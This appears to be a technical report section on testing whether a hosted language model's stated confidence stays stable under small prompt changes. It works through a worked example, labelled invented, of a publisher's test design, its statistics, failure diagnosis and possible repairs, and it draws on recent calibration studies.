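Most of these numbers come from models that stronger ones have since replaced. Xia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also the strongest model Obadinma and Zhu tested, and they ran only some of the searches on it because of the cost. Zhou and colleagues included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Karanam and Bhargav's classifier dates from 2019 and is not a chatbot.

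Current models usually reason before they answer, and the evidence on how this affects confidence is mixed. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's robustness score from 51 to 63 in Zhou and colleagues' test. Xia and colleagues found almost no difference in robustness between reasoning models and ordinary ones, whose verbalized confidence scored 0.98 or 0.99 on every question set. The reasoning models' verbalized confidence was no more sensitive to the answer than the ordinary models', and it was less sensitive on three of the four sets. As Xia and colleagues point out, short factual questions may need little reasoning, so harder questions could give a different result.

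Studies of related questions have tested newer models, and their results, described earlier, fit the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro often stated a confidence of exactly 100, and switching between equivalent rating prompts moved some of the DeepSeek and Sonnet models' ratings across a decision threshold.

None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Their results suggest what to measure on such a model, including how often its confidence shifts by a large amount, how often its answer changes and how it responds to a wrong answer, but they don't show what the values would be.

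## A worked test of a hosted model

Suppose a publisher of reference books uses a hosted model to answer readers' factual questions. The service returns only text. If the model states a confidence of at least 0.7, the publisher's software sends the answer to the reader. Otherwise, an editor takes over. A test team wants to know whether small changes to the prompt affect that decision. This example is invented, except for figures credited to a named study.

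### The plan

The team draws 200 questions from past requests and puts each into this prompt:

> Answer the question in as few words as possible. Then state the probability that your answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Write the answer on a line beginning "Answer:" and the number on a line beginning "Confidence:". If you cannot answer, write only "Answer: none".
>
> Question: In what year did the Suez Canal open?

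Each question has four variants, which change one part of the prompt at a time:

- **Typos:** "canal" becomes "cnaal".
- **Paraphrase:** "The Suez Canal opened in what year?"
- **Answering instruction:** "Answer the question as briefly as you can."
- **Confidence instruction:** "Then state how likely your answer is to be correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100."

Running each of the 1,000 inputs five times takes 200 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 calls, or about $100 at two cents a reply. The team makes the calls in five rounds, each covering all 1,000 inputs in a new random order.

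Before the first call, the team writes down its failure rule:

1. A pair of replies is broken if the answers differ in meaning or the confidences are more than 0.10 apart.
2. The excess is the share of broken pairs between the original and the variant, minus the average share among control pairs of each.
3. A variant passes if the whole confidence interval for the excess lies below 5 percentage points, and fails if the whole interval lies above. Otherwise the result is undecided.

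The tolerance is based on the threshold. In a pilot, most answers had a confidence of 0.80 or more, so a drop of 0.10 would leave them at 0.70 or above. The 5-point limit is a business decision about how much extra inconsistency the publisher will accept.

Fixing the rule in advance stops the team from choosing one that suits the results. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put their hypotheses and pass rules in a dated record before testing five small Qwen models. Two of their five hypotheses turned out to be false, and they could not test another. They later repeated one analysis in finer detail and labelled it a follow-up because they already knew the first result.

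The Suez Canal question shows how the rule works. The five original replies give confidences of 90, 90, 90, 95 and 95, and the five replies to the new confidence instruction give 75, 80, 80, 80 and 90. Every answer is 1869. Of the 25 pairs between the two wordings, 11 (44%) break the rule because their confidences differ by more than 10 points. None of the ten original control pairs breaks it, and one of the ten variant control pairs does, for an average of 5%. The excess is 44% minus 5%, or 39 percentage points.

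Whole numbers also prevent a software error. Most programming languages calculate 0.8 − 0.7 as slightly more than 0.1, so a careless comparison would count a permitted shift as a violation.

### Reading the replies

The software reads the last line beginning "Confidence:" and accepts a whole number from 0 to 100, with or without a percent sign. It rejects "0.9", which could mean 90% or less than 1%. The team saves every reply in full so it can correct the parsing rule later without calling the model again.

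A parser can work for one prompt wording and fail for another. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open-weight models with several prompts. With one paraphrased prompt, their parser could read a confidence figure in fewer than 5% of a Mistral model's replies on three of five datasets. With three other prompts, it could read one in at least 80% of replies in 12 of 15 prompt-dataset combinations, so an average over all the prompts would have hidden the problem.

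A pilot can catch such failures if it is large enough. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tried three prompt templates on five items with each of two models. The best template produced five readable replies from one model but only one from the other. Five items are enough to reveal a failure that bad, but if 10% of replies were unreadable, a five-call pilot would miss the problem 59% of the time. The team therefore makes 50 pilot calls for each kind of input.

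The software treats a refusal, "unknown" and "I don't know" as the same answer, "none", so two refusals match but a refusal and "1869" do not. This matters because Cho and colleagues traced 31% of the false alarms in their question-answering tests to software that failed to match different ways of saying that the answer was unknown.

The team counts a reply with an answer but no readable confidence as below 0.7, because the live system would send it to an editor. It leaves such replies out of the broken-pair calculation, then repeats the calculation with every affected pair counted as broken. If the verdict changes, the variant is undecided. The team retries calls that fail to connect but never retries completed replies, because repeating a question until a number appears would favour cases where the model readily gives one.

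### Results and verdicts

The table shows the invented results. The broken pairs include the flips. A question crosses the 0.7 threshold if most of its original replies fall on one side and most of its variant replies fall on the other.

| Variant | Broken control pairs | Broken variant pairs | Excess in points (interval) | Flip rate, control and variant | Questions crossing 0.7 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
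| Answering instruction | 8% | 9% | 1 (−1 to 3) | 3%, 3% | 2% | Pass |
| Paraphrase | 8% | 10% | 2 (−0.5 to 4.5) | 3%, 4% | 3% | Pass |
| Typos | 9% | 13% | 4 (0.5 to 7.5) | 4%, 7% | 4% | Undecided |
| Confidence instruction | 9% | 28% | 19 (13 to 25) | 3%, 3% | 15% | Fail |

Each variant has 5,000 pairs, but the 25 pairs for one question share the same ten replies. The team therefore calculates one excess per question and treats the 200 results as its sample. For typos, these results have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the standard error is 20/√200, or 1.4 points. The interval extends 2.5 standard errors each way, rather than the usual 1.96, to keep the risk of any false verdict across the four variants near 5%.

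The new answering instruction passes clearly. Its whole interval is below 5, and its flip rate matches the control, with about 2% of questions crossing 0.7 both in the real results and when the team shuffles the replies between the two wordings. The team also checks that the model doesn't give the same confidence every time. The most common figure, 95, makes up 38% of the original replies, and the rest range from 30 to 100. Ghosh and colleagues similarly required at least three distinct values, which excluded a model that had used almost only "certain" and "no idea" on a five-label scale.

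The paraphrases pass by a small margin, and with a limit of 4 points they would have been undecided.

For typos, the interval excludes zero, so misspellings have some effect, but it could be below or above the publisher's limit. New questions would help more than further runs of the same ones. With 600 new questions, which would take 6,000 calls, the interval would extend about 2 points each way. That would usually show whether the effect is within the limit if the true excess were 2 or 8 points, but not if it were 4. The team should analyse the new questions separately, because it decided to collect them after seeing the first result. Adding a few questions at a time until the interval cleared the limit would make a false verdict more likely. Until the question is settled, nobody should describe the system as stable under typos.

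The new confidence instruction fails the test. Answers flip no more often than in the control, so the excess comes from the model giving the same answer with different confidence. Average confidence fell from 0.88 to 0.81. Confidence crossed the threshold on 30 questions, falling below it on 28, so a service handling 1,000 questions a day would send about 130 more to editors.

A shift of this size is realistic. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that switching between equivalent requests for confidence in a fixed answer changed the reported confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. It compared single replies, so some of that change may have been run-to-run variation.

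### Diagnosing the failure

In ordinary software, a failed test often leads to a particular piece of code. Terragni points out that a violation by a language model can't be traced this way, because the cause may lie in the prompt, the surrounding software or the model itself. The team can still tell five likely causes apart without access to the model's internals.

| Cause | How it shows | Follow-up | Needs marked answers? |
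|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid variant | The same questions fail in every run, and readers see a change in meaning | People read broken and unbroken pairs without seeing the confidences | No |
| Parsing error | Figures are missing or pile up at 0 under one wording | Correct the parser and apply it to the saved replies | No |
| Run-to-run variation | Control pairs break about as often as variant pairs | Repeat both wordings with fresh, interleaved calls | No |
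| Real loss of accuracy | Answers flip more often and confidence falls | Compare the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy | Yes |
| Wording of the confidence request | Answers stay the same but confidence shifts | Fix the answer and reword only the request | No, except to find out which wording is more accurate |

The team checks parsing first because this needs no new calls to the model. The software could read 99% of replies under both confidence instructions, and the confidence figures do not cluster at 0. In *Not One Belief* (2026), by contrast, a Llama model's confidence appeared to fall by 0.537, but the result was untrustworthy because the figures clustered at 0. Karmakar and Chatterjee show how large a parsing error can be. Their software read only the first character of each reply, and when they asked models to reason before answering, average accuracy on a science test seemed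 to fall from 0.80 to 0.14. Applying a better parsing rule to the same replies raised the measured accuracy to 0.76.

The variant is easy to check because the same sentence replaced the original instruction in all 200 prompts. Both sentences are requests for the chance of being correct, on the same scale. A change in tone would have been a problem, since *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that attitude cues added to a prompt raised stated confidence. Run-to-run variation cannot explain the failure either, because 28% of variant pairs violated the expected relation, compared with 9% of control pairs.

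Next the team holds the answers fixed. Each new prompt contains the question and the model's earlier answer, and asks only for a confidence, in one of the two wordings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a similar prompt, which told the model that it had given the answer before. The team attributes the answer to the model in both wordings, so that its supposed source cannot affect the comparison. Five runs of each wording take 2,000 calls. The excess is 18 points, almost as large as before, so the wording of the request is enough to cause the shift. If the excess had disappeared, the team would have suspected that the change in wording had affected how the model worked out its answers.

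Finally, editors mark the answers right or wrong. Accuracy is 80% under both wordings, so the fall in confidence does not reflect worse answers. The new wording failed the test because its confidence differed from the original's, but its average confidence of 0.81 is closer to the model's accuracy than the original's 0.88.

Typos had a different effect, lowering accuracy from 80% to 76% and average confidence from 0.88 to 0.85. Confidence fell about as much as accuracy, as it should have, although 200 questions allow only a rough comparison. The publisher could reduce this effect by correcting readers' spelling before sending their questions to the model.

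The marking needs checking too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, automatic marking rejected four correct answers from a DeepSeek model and three from Claude Sonnet 5, and each looked like a confident mistake until somebody read it.

### What black-box access cannot settle

The fixed-answer run shows that the confidence request matters, but not what happens inside the model. Researchers with access to a model's internals can study this. Zhao and colleagues searched a small Qwen model for the components that inflate its stated confidence, then repeated the search with three other confidence requests. Six to eight of the ten most important components matched those found with the original request, although the measured effect varied about threefold.

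The test also covers only the changes that the team tried. They used 200 paraphrases, so that result gives some evidence about other paraphrases written in the same way. But they tried only one new confidence instruction. The interval of 13 to 25 points describes how the result might vary with other questions, not with other instructions, so a third wording could produce no shift or a larger one. Other models may behave differently. In *Not One Belief*, one Qwen model's stated confidence fell on all six datasets, but Phi-4's moved in the opposite direction.

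The team also cannot tell whether the stated confidence reflects any internal estimate. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes a real evaluation of the answer's quality from a readout of how fluently the model produced it. Both processes could generate the same text, and the paper studies the question inside open-weight models. The stated confidence may also leave out useful information that the model has. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, although their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

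The verdict may no longer hold after a model update, and the company may not announce one. Chauvin and colleagues detected changes and asked several hosting companies about them. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. Terragni recommends rerunning the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes. Since the team may not know when the model has changed, it could also repeat 40 of the questions every week and run the full test if the results change.

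### Repairs and their risks

The simplest repair is to keep one confidence instruction and require a new test before anyone edits it. The publisher writes that instruction, so readers cannot change it by accident. But the model remains just as sensitive to the wording, and the threshold of 0.7 is valid only for the instruction the team has checked against marked answers.

A new format can also change which answers look doubtful. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule that penalized mistakes. Rank correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. When the models had stated a confidence of 90 or more, they still passed 26.8% of the time. But the models were small and the changes of format were large. Scores from the two similar requests in *Look It Up* were much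 more strongly correlated.

Asking the model to state its confidence more accurately may not help. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* added an instruction to make stated confidence reflect the model's internal probabilities. The instruction did not significantly change average confidence or its correlation with those probabilities.

Another repair, used in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), is to ask the question in several wordings and average the confidences. With three wordings, averaging cuts the variance caused by wording to a third if the wordings' effects are independent, but it triples the number of calls. The team also needs a rule for conflicting answers. Suppose two wordings give 1869 at 0.9 and a third gives 1859 at 0.9. Averaging only the replies with 1869 gives 0.9 and ignores the disagreement. The third reply leaves at most 0.1 for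 1869, so a fairer average is at most (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or 0.63, which would send the question to an editor.

Averaging cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, all three extra replies repeated the original wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Averaging stated confidence with a score for this agreement improved DeepSeek's Brier score from 0.042 to 0.040 and worsened Sonnet's from 0.049 to 0.069, but neither change was statistically reliable.

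With marked answers, the publisher can rescale the confidence. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested a method that learns a single number, τ, and divides the log-odds of each stated confidence by it:

ln(c_new/(1 − c_new)) = ln(c/(1 − c))/τ

On one set of questions, this rescaling cut GPT-4.1's expected calibration error from 0.322 to 0.016. It preserves the order of the confidences, so it cannot improve how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the related point that rescaling does not change how the model generates its confidence figure.

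Rescaling can also make instability worse. With τ = 4, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.76 and one of 0.95 becomes 0.68. The shift between them grows from 0.04, which was well within the tolerance, to 0.08, which crosses the threshold. A stated confidence of exactly 1 stays at 1, because its log-odds are infinite. The team should therefore apply the formula to its saved replies and recalculate the verdicts, which needs no new calls.

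Training could change how the model produces its confidence, but it requires the weights or a service that allows fine-tuning. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models with a version of the Brier score, which rewards confidence that matches the chance of being correct. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training substantially lowered confidence in wrong answers. Training can also fail, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a negative result from its planned experiment on a Gemma model, along with a fix devised afterwards.

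Training for stability alone is riskier, because it can push a model towards a constant confidence. Adding a reward for accuracy reduces the danger but does not remove it. Suppose the true chances of being correct vary between questions with variance S² around an average m, and each wording adds independent noise with variance W² to the model's estimate. Suppose also that training can only multiply the estimate's distance from m by some factor k. If training minimizes the squared errors under two wordings plus λ times the squared gap between them, the best factor is

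k = S²/(S² + (1 + λ)W²)

As λ grows, k approaches zero and every confidence approaches m. For example, if m is 0.80, S is 0.15 and W is 0.08, a question with a true chance of 0.65 gets an average confidence of 0.68 when λ is 0, so it usually goes to an editor. When λ is 10, it gets 0.76. The model now looks more stable, but the doubtful answer goes straight to the reader. Teaching the model to ignore the wording would reduce W instead and avoid this problem. To find out which effect the training had, the team should also ask the retrained model to rate wrong answers and check that its confidence still falls.
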